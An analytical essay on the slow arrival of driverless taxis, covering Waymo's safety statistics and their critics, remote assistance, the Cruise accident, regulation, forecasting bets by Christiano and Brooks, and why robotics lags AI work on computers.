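Injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists. The biggest gain was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. Front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48 percent, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and in many of these a human driver ran into the Waymo car.

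Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32 percent that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust its figures for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury.

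Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers, used a different method. They read the description of every crash that driverless operators reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared those crashes with raw police data for the same urban areas. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then.

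| Area | Waymo: fewer injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues: fewer injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues: fewer crashes of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 76% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 77% | 71% |
| Austin | 84% | none recorded | 3% more |
| All areas | 82% | 81% | 68% |

(The Austin figures from Teoh and colleagues rest on very few miles.)

The totals for injuries agree almost perfectly, even though the human benchmarks behind them differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's benchmark is higher because it gives more weight to dense streets and adds unreported crashes, while the other covers a wider urban area. Waymo's method also produces a higher rate for its own cars, because it counts minor alleged injuries, so the two differences partly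 cancel. The finding that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes is therefore solid, but the exact percentage for a given city is uncertain.

### What the critics say

Zipper (2026) collected the main objections in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told him that comparing Waymo with human driving in general is unfair because Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both studies above leave out freeways, which partly answers his objection. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones. Neither study could match the two groups by speed limit, because nobody publishes human mileage in that detail. The record also includes no significant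 snow and no freeway driving, and Waymo's cars have had their worst recent trouble on freeways.

Liu also wanted an unbiased analysis with raw data. Waymo replied that its crash and location data are public, and six months later the insurers' institute published its study. That study still relies on Waymo's mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need them because it compares only the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but they can't show how often the cars crash.

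Another dispute is over which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't mean beating a careful driver. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. Insurance claims allow a somewhat tougher comparison, with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

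Koopman points out that the cars are empty for about half of their California miles, and an empty car has no passengers to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted, and agree that this lowers the injury rate. But airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty cars can't be the main reason for the lower injury rate.

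The critics' strongest argument concerns deaths. When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, neither of which they directly caused. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that this was one fatal crash per 63 million miles, a worse rate than that of American drivers, who go about 80 million miles per death. But the two rates count miles differently. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars, while Waymo's rate includes only Waymo's miles. Going by the totals in Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles when counted the same way as Waymo, so Waymo's rate looks slightly better.

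Neither result means much, because two events are compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 520 million. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Koopman expects a clear answer at around two billion miles, which would be enough, by Kalra and Paddock's formula, to detect that a fleet was about 40 percent safer than human drivers. Reaching that total would take more than eight years at the pace of early 2026, or less than two with five times as many cars.

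People also disagree about how much proof to demand. The security expert Bruce Schneier presents two medical analogies in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A neurosurgeon argued that the results are so good that holding the cars back is like continuing to give patients a placebo. Critics who had written a book on driverless cars replied that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. But a drug trial compares deaths among treated and untreated patients, and by that standard a death involving a driverless car isn't enough to stop the trial. The critics would have a better case if they argued that people on the street never agreed to take part.

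### What a taxi service needs

Even when its cars drive well in one city, Waymo has to repeat the stages of testing in each new city, map it, and check that its safety case still holds there before opening a taxi service. It announced Tampa in November 2025 and opened there on September 1, 2026, a little over nine months later, according to the dates in Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Waymo's second city had taken two years and its third had taken one. Waymo can also extend a service quickly once it is running. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company was adding that area across five metropolitan areas in one week of October 2026.

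The faster pace of openings supports the view that much of the early delay came from work a company has to do only once, such as learning how to validate a city, staff a depot or train the local fire department. But openings would also have sped up if the cars needed less local testing because they drove better, and the opening dates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The cars need depots where people charge, repair and clean them. Cleaning isn't trivial, since there is no driver to deter the worst behavior, as there normally is in a taxi. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a depot worker about what passengers leave on the back seat. The cars also earn nothing on trips to the depot or between riders. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,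 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Reliable figures for the cost of a robotaxi are scarce. Waymo is moving from a modified Jaguar to a purpose-built vehicle, the Ojai, and had about 300 Ojais in service in August 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) calls the Ojai more cost-effective but gives no price. Ride counts still allow a rough estimate of how much the price matters. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides in February came to about 19 a day per car. If a car lasts five years at that rate, every $100,000 of its price adds a little under $3 to each ride. That is a real but not prohibitive disadvantage against a human driver in an ordinary car, and it gets much worse if the cars stand idle.

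The number of cars now seems to limit growth. Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October 2026 and plans to have five times as many, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

Insurance also changes, because with no driver to blame, injured people and their lawyers seek compensation from the company. The company has to carry that risk itself or find an insurer who will price it. An insurer faces a version of Kalra and Paddock's problem, because claims from Phoenix streets are only a limited guide to the risk in a new city or on a freeway.

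### Remote assistance

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40-hour weeks. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the agents are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines.

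Those 70 seats supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so there can't be a hidden human driver behind each car. But the ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help. If a typical answer took 30 seconds, the agents could handle a request every three miles, but they might also spend most of their shifts waiting. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office investigated refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

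Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's staff generally give only advice, which the car can reject. Some of its American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but Waymo told Congress that they had never done this outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

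Markey's office doubts that the cars reliably reject bad advice. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car drove past a school bus that had its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The office also objects that Waymo's agents abroad need only a local driver's license and that their connection is slower, with a typical delay of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 from American centers. As long as the scene hasn't changed in the meantime, the delay matters much less for an agent telling a waiting car whether a road is closed than it would for someone steering.

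Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that claims about the cars' safety mean little without information about this human help. But the crash record already includes the agents' effects, good and bad, so it can still be used to judge whether the service is safe. Her objection is stronger when the record is used to judge how well the software drives by itself or how cheaply the service can grow. If requests per mile don't fall, a fleet five times as large needs five times as many agents, and the San Francisco power cut showed the problem with many cars requesting help at once.

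### The Cruise accident

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet to the curb. She survived with serious injuries.

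A person would probably have stayed put. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, and here it did much of the harm.

Cruise met with California DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. On October 24 the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city, and Vogt, its chief executive, resigned in November. Cruise paid the victim roughly $10 million, according to Zipper, and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

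Cruise's average was good only in its disengagement reports, though people often say that one terrible crash outweighed a good average. Its driverless cars had collided more often than IDTechEx estimated human drivers did in the city, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it did not publish full mileage. Without a strong public record, Cruise had little evidence to counter the video.

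Waymo has since been involved in fatal crashes and a collision with a nine-year-old child in a school zone, and regulators have responded with investigations and limits on particular roads. Waymo caused nothing as gruesome as the dragging, but it also had far more published evidence than Cruise, and regulators had not accused it of hiding a recording. Cruise's case suggests a company can lose everything in three weeks if a bad accident also makes regulators stop believing what it tells them. A rational competitor would therefore expand more slowly than its average crash rate seems to justify.

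### Rules or technology

If permits had caused most of the delay, driverless taxis should have spread first and fastest where companies didn't need them. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless cars operate without a state permit, though it has since added a permit requirement. Arizona has allowed driverless cars under light rules since 2018. California requires permits in stages, from the DMV for the cars and from the Public Utilities Commission for the taxi service.

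Arizona was two years ahead of California. But Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, though no Arizona rule kept it from driving more. California became Waymo's largest market despite its strict rules, with 149.5 million driverless miles by June 2026, compared with 92.1 million in Phoenix and 21.1 million in Austin. Phoenix also has wide streets and little rain, so it would have had some of its head start under any law.

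Texas, where Tesla had its headquarters, would have allowed driverless taxis, yet the company kept safety monitors in its Austin cars until 2026. Since the state wasn't holding Tesla back, the remaining explanations are that the cars weren't ready or that Tesla couldn't be sure they were.

California's permit process did cause some delay. Waymo was carrying members of the public in San Francisco without a driver in 2022 but could not charge for those rides until August 2023. More recently, permits seem to have added little delay. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported that San Diego got its final approval in August 2026. The service opened within weeks. Comparing states may understate the effect of regulation, though, because the threat of regulation in one state can affect what companies do in others. When California suspended Cruise, the company also parked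 its cars in Arizona and Texas.

China is a rougher comparison. Its city governments were eager for driverless taxis and set aside districts for them. In August 2022 the search company Baidu announced that Wuhan and Chongqing would let it charge for rides with nobody at the wheel. California, which made companies apply stage by stage, had given Cruise similar permission for part of San Francisco that June. The companies, the streets and the wages of human drivers all differed, so the similar timing could be partly a coincidence. Still, the approvals came within about two months of each other, which is hard to explain if companies in both countries were mainly waiting for permits.

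## The view that the lag has been overstated

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who lost about a dozen bets on self-driving cars, thinks people exaggerate how far off informed forecasters were about when the cars would arrive. By his account, most people who knew the field always expected them later than the dates in headlines.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. That April he put the probability at 60 percent. An even-odds bet at that probability gains an average of only 20 cents per dollar staked, and he mainly wanted to put his position on record. His estimate fell to between 50 and 60 percent by mid-2017 and below 50 percent by 2018.

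He lost, because in July 2023 only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly met the terms. Waymo and Cruise still had waiting lists in San Francisco, where many Cruise users could get a car only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. and in half the city. Even a very generous count at the time, which included cities where Cruise had only announced plans, came to only eight cities.

Looking back that month, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40 percent. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He had given too little weight to the experts, who knew about obstacles they found hard to describe. He had also underestimated the gap between a car that drives pretty well and one that is good enough.

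But he also argued that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. By 2023 the technology and the rules allowed driverless services, so the date of the tenth city depended on things that could easily have gone differently, such as the pandemic, which set ride-hailing back.

The people Christiano consulted in 2016 were more skeptical than he was. Almost everyone he asked thought 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. People in the field tended to think even 30 percent was too high. He concludes that the evidence for wild optimism is limited to vague headlines, Musk's statements and company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify.

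At least one public exchange fits his account. In 2019, Brooks forecast that there would be no Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI enthusiast who invests in Chinese AI companies, replied that if there were a million robotaxis, he would eat them, and Brooks offered to join him.

### When Waymo reached ten cities

After Christiano conceded, a reader asked whether he would take the same bet at even odds for July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate was that members of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest American cities in about two and a half years, or around the end of January 2026. As a sign of how unstable the estimate was, he said he had first written two years and changed it within a minute.

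On February 24, 2026, Waymo began carrying members of the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. This brought its total to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). On that count, Christiano's median was less than a month too early.

Which cities belong in the count depends partly on whether population is measured within the city limits or across the metropolitan area. Orlando is among the fifty largest by metropolitan area but not by city limits. San Jose is among the fifty largest by city limits, and Waymo has served it since November 2025 as part of the Bay Area. Replacing Orlando with San Jose still gives ten.

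A harder problem is that in February, only people Waymo invited could ride, and it selected them from the tens of thousands in the four new cities who had downloaded its app. Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) later announced the end of invitations, starting with Miami and Orlando.

| City | First public riders, 2026 | Open to anyone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | by February | April 15 |
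| Orlando | February 24 | April 15 |
| Nashville | April | summer |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 |
| San Diego | September | October 14 |

Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta were already open. If Orlando doesn't count and San Jose counts as part of San Francisco, Houston was the ninth large city open to anyone. Waymo opened the tenth and eleventh on October 14, when it stopped requiring invitations in San Antonio and San Diego. This stricter date is fairer because in 2023 Christiano had not counted San Francisco while Waymo was choosing riders from a waiting list. By this date, his median was eight or nine months too early, which is still a good forecast from someone who said he knew only what had been publicly announced.

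Austin and Atlanta are slightly doubtful cases. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that riders there book through Uber and can't be sure of getting a driverless car. Without those two, there are still ten cities on October 14 if San Jose is counted separately.

Either way, Christiano would have won the July 2028 bet with well over a year to spare. His original bets missed by about three years, since he had allowed a little over seven years and reaching ten cities took about ten years.

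Some of his bets required the service to handle more than half of a city's commutes, a much tougher condition. He proposed to estimate this by multiplying the share of days with weather the cars can drive in by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. A service that runs on 95 percent of days and includes half the endpoints would score 47.5 percent and fail. His median for ten cities under this condition was three and a half years, or about the end of January 2027. Las Vegas, where Waymo started with a small area around the Strip, would be unlikely to pass. A city's commuters may also get little use from the service while its cars stay off the freeways.

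### What one miss shows about a probability

Suppose three people had put the chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by July 2023 at 60 percent (Christiano's 2016 forecast), 35 percent (the middle of his hindsight range) and 10 percent. The miss favors the most skeptical forecaster over Christiano, but only by a ratio of 2.25, since they gave it chances of 90 and 40 percent. Someone who trusted the three equally beforehand should afterwards put 46 percent on the most skeptical forecaster, 33 percent on the middle one and 21 percent on Christiano. It would take four independent misses to favor the 10 percent forecaster over the 60 percent one by more than 20 to 1. Christiano lost a dozen bets, but they weren't independent because they were all on nearly the same event.

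A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The three forecasters would get 0.36, 0.12 and 0.01.

That score ignores everything after the deadline, and the later arrival is evidence too. A person who gave ten cities only a 10 percent chance in seven years would probably not have expected them three years after that. To see how much this matters, let $p$ be each forecaster's probability for July 2023, which was about 7.3 years away in April 2016. If the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't yet arrived, the chance that it is still missing after $t$ years is $(1-p)^{t/7.3}$. The chance of missing the deadline but arriving by October 2026, after 10.5 years,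 is then

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^{10.5/7.3}.$$

A constant yearly chance is unrealistic for a technology still in testing. If the chance instead grows with the square of the time elapsed, the exponent $10.5/7.3$ becomes $(10.5/7.3)^3$.

| Forecast for July 2023 | Chance given to a miss | Chance given to a miss, then arrival by October 2026 (constant yearly chance) | The same (rising yearly chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
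| 60% | 40% | 13% | 33% |
| 35% | 65% | 11% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 4% | 17% |

On both assumptions, the 10 percent forecaster now does worst, by a factor of two or three. That supports Christiano's claim that 10 percent was no more reasonable than 60. However, the result depends on how each forecaster spread the remaining probability. Someone who gave 10 percent for 2023 because they were nearly sure of 2026 would beat all three, but a probability for one date doesn't show that.

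### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every January since. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists them all. These are the ones about driverless taxis, with what has happened since:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
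| Services in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Ten cities in 2026, but with dedicated cars |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 cities by September 2026 |
| A service in part of a major city with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Service on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Undecided |

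He was right that services would spread slowly. In mid-2026 he declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo could not go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo has since reached 15 cities, but it would still have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to reach fifty.

Brooks admitted in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one in his 2032 prediction, eight years before that date. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised. His main reason for not marking it wrong is that people still help the cars. He lists customer agents, remote assistants, and gig workers who get about $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

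He is too generous to himself here. The test he set in 2019 had no condition about remote staff, and Waymo passes it. The word "arbitrary" in his 2018 prediction gives him a better defense. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house. Even so, a service that sometimes leaves people a short walk away is much closer to his 2032 item than he expected anyone to get in the 2020s.

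The form of Brooks's predictions also makes his record look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it stays correct even if the event never happens. Brooks gave 2021 as the earliest date for a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars, and that prediction counts as a success even though nobody has built one. His only driving prediction with a latest date is that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizable area by 2031. He now says that one is "in grave danger" because no city, except perhaps Singapore, has given it any thought. Since he attached no probabilities to his predictions, nobody can calculate a Brier score for them to compare with Christiano's.

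Judgments of skeptics like Brooks have also depended on when they were made. In January 2024, a few months after Cruise lost its permits, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) introduced his sixth scorecard by describing skeptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone five months later. Piekniewski's prediction, based on disengagement rates, that there would be no safe deployment before 2030 also shows that informed people could be too pessimistic.

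### Other bets and a prediction market

The oldest bet with clear terms dates from 2010. Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Tim Lee disagreed and bet him $500 that on her sixteenth birthday, in 2026, a person without a license would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) printed the terms.

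Lee was right, because Waymo had not opened to the public in either city by early December 2026, and no driverless taxi offers the long drive between cities that the trip would need. His reasons have held up less well. As National Review reported, he expected timid regulators and lawsuits against carmakers to delay the process beyond 2026, even if the technology worked. Texas and Arizona allowed the cars years ago, and the cars spread slowly there too. He also doubted that consumers would be able to use self-driving cars before the 2030s, but driverless taxis became available to them sooner.

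John Carmack, who co-created the video game Doom, has bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, that Level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. The bet is still open, and the loser will give $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines a major city as any of the ten most populous in the country and Level 5 as driving under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, with no attention from the passenger.

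Waymo already carries the public in several of those ten cities, so the bet depends on the level of automation. A car that works only in mapped areas is Level 4 however well it drives there, and Waymo's cars currently don't use freeways anywhere. Atwood looks likely to win. But a Carmack loss would be weak evidence of when useful driverless cars arrived, since people were hailing them in Phoenix a decade before the deadline.

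Prediction markets give probabilities, though usually over much shorter periods. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of June 2025, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that Tesla would launch a robotaxi service in July at less than one in three. Tesla had started carrying passengers in Austin a week earlier, but the market's terms excluded services limited to employees or invited testers. Tesla did not meet those terms in July, and according to Brooks, its paying customers in mid-December were still people the company had vetted. The traders' Brier score was below 0.11, much better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. They had allowed for the difference between a Tesla announcement and a public service, a difference missing from many headlines.

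### Objections

Christiano's acquaintances are a small and unrepresentative sample. Only three of them worked on self-driving cars. If the industry had been evenly split between skeptics and optimists, three people picked at random would all have been skeptics one time in eight. These three weren't picked at random, because people who agreed with his 60 percent had no reason to bet against him, so taking bets would mostly have put him in touch with people who thought he was wrong. He also gave his account of what they told him seven years later, although he made the bets at the time.

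Other informed people were far more optimistic in public. Brooks keeps a list of twenty dated predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Executives have reasons to promise more than they believe, so their private estimates may have been closer to those of Christiano's three engineers. But if so, they were misleading everyone else, and the informed opinion that the public heard was still far too optimistic.

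The investments are harder to explain away than Christiano suggests. A modest chance of a huge business can justify a high valuation, as he says, but the valuation also depends on when the profits are expected. An investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year values a payoff in fifteen years at less than a sixth of the same payoff in five. High valuations in the late 2010s therefore suggest that investors saw a real chance of large profits fairly soon. In 2018 Waymo also made deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Seven years later its whole commercial fleet was about 2,000 cars. The deals committed Waymo to buying far fewer cars than the maximum, so they don't prove that it expected to need 82,000, but it evidently thought it might.

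Several companies with good inside information gave up on developing self-driving cars when the wait grew longer. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota, and Apple closed its project. These exits are hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry had expected a slow arrival all along.

The most serious objection to this view is that the public was promised more than a service in ten cities. Brooks recalls that people originally imagined a family car that would drive itself anywhere, and that "self-driving" came to mean a taxi service only later. Karpathy said in October 2025 that self-driving was still nowhere near done, because he counts it as done only when it is so widespread that people no longer need a driver's license. By that standard, the cars that optimists predicted for 2020 or 2021 have still not arrived, and nobody can yet say how late they will be.

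Christiano's record can't be used to answer this objection, because he bet on availability, and a few thousand cars were enough to offer service in ten cities. Waymo now drives about 17 million miles a month, roughly one in every 15,000 miles that Americans travel by road, and most Americans live where no driverless taxi will pick them up.

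## Why physical work may be harder for AI than work on a computer

Some people think self-driving cars took so long simply because driving is physical work, and "atoms are harder than bits." If they are right, AI that moves things should spread more slowly than AI that writes text or software, even where nobody can get hurt. Their view combines five claims: movement is inherently hard for machines, there is little data to learn it from, practice is slow, the computer has to fit on the machine, and somebody has to build the machines. Better AI models weaken some of these claims much more than others.

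### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them even "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to make people so good at both that they notice no effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed it feels hard mainly because people haven't mastered it. The robotics start-up Physical Intelligence makes the same point with chess, where finding a move is easy for a computer but picking up the piece is very difficult.

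Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for AI, because communication is also old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He expects a skill to be hard for AI if it is old and has mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, far too little to store the roughly 100 terabytes in the brain's connections, so he argues that evolution must have improved how the brain learns. On this account, AI can make up for its worse learning methods only with more data and computing power.

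Erdil also predicts that automation should come early for skills at which the best people far outperform the average person with the same training, because evolution has probably done little to optimize those skills. In December 2024 he put software engineering, digital art and the abstract parts of mathematics and science in that group, and expected the more dexterous work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later. His order has held up so far. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, wrote 21 months later that virtually all of AI's visible progress was in knowledge work.

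The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the general claim. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers ignore these tasks as boring or hopeless, so the ones that remain seem to show a paradox. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough existed before Moravec published his book.

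The selection problem undermines Moravec's paradox as a general law, but it matters less for Erdil's list, which he wrote in advance. Self-driving fits his test less well. Most people learn to drive about equally well, so by his test, driving should resist automation for a long time, yet driverless taxis reached 15 cities before any robot could reliably clean a kitchen. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that a robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. The paradox may explain why physical work came after writing and programming, but it doesn't explain the order within physical work.

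### Records of movement

*Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that companies use to train a large model. People had already produced that material for other reasons. Training a robot requires video matched with motor commands, which hardly anyone was recording. Companies mostly collect it by teleoperation, where a person repeatedly steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. In August 2025, the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data.

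| Data | Years of continuous reading, viewing or recording |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model | about 100,000 |
| All videos on YouTube | about 35,000 |
| Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, at an assumed 20 miles per hour | about 1,500 |
| Package sorting by machines from Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics | 22 |
| Xiaomi's recordings of hand movements, 2026 | 11 |
| Largest teleoperation dataset, August 2025 | about 1 |

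Self-driving companies were never this short of data, because people already drive and their cars can record them. A shortage of data therefore explains much less about cars than about household robots.

Goldberg calculated that at the 2025 rate, collecting as much data for robots as for language would take 100,000 years. The rate has since risen sharply. The data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours in one year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Recording 100,000 years of data would take about 877 million hours of work, which would cost about $18 billion at an assumed $20 an hour. That is expensive but not out of reach. The recordings would also have to be varied, because a million hours of towel folding wouldn't help much with plumbing.

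In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi measured how much the extra data helps. It had people do tasks without a robot, using hand-held grippers fitted with cameras, and used a separate AI model to label the recordings. It then trained copies of one model on different amounts of this data, adapted each to real robots in the same way, and tested them on four tidying and packing tasks in rooms they had not been trained in.

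| Hours of hand-movement data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, eight times as much data roughly halved the failure rate, from 47 to 25 percent. That means failures fall roughly as the amount of data to the power $-0.3$. If this continued, reaching a 1 percent failure rate would take

$$20{,}000 \times 25^{1/0.3} \approx 900 \text{ million hours},$$

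or about 100,000 years, much the same as Goldberg's figure. The agreement is a coincidence, and this is just the kind of trend line that failed for disengagement rates. With an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the answer would be about 7,000 years.

The best evidence that robots may not need so much data comes from Apple. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model, view camera images and move a robot arm by writing code. They gave it no demonstrations or ready-made routines for grasping or placing. The model succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials across 12 tasks, compared with 49 and 30 for two leading models trained specifically on robot data. In one trial, a bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip, so the model slid a plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

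The comparison was somewhat uneven because only the general model could recover after a collision stopped the arm. Without that ability, it still succeeded in 94 trials, far more than the others. This suggests that much of what robots lacked was an understanding of objects and instructions that a model can get from text and images.

Videos and human demonstrations leave out many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently, according to Scott Kuindersma, who worked on humanoid robots at Boston Dynamics for many years (Quanta Magazine, *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026). For example, a video of someone opening a bottle doesn't record the resistance they feel.

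### Practice and simulation

A programming model can try a thousand solutions overnight and delete the failures, whereas a robot makes one attempt at a time, and some failures, such as dropping a glass, leave a mess that a person has to clean up.

Even checking that a robot works is slow. As with Kalra and Paddock's calculation for cars, showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ attempts without a failure. The Apple system needed an average of 280 seconds per success. At that speed, showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent would take 300 attempts and 23 hours of arm time, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 attempts and 97 days, not counting time spent resetting the table. More arms would shorten the wait, but they cost money and wear out. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the same point about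 automated research. An AI that designs better robot software needs expensive trials in the world, whereas one that designs better AI can test its ideas inside a computer.

Simulation is the obvious way around this, and it has worked for walking. Engineers used to program each movement from simplified equations of the robot's body. Now they train a neural network in many simulated runs and then transfer it to the real machine. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried this before, but robots with conventional motors broke whenever they made a mistake. His springier electric motors, which spread over the past decade, let robots survive those mistakes.

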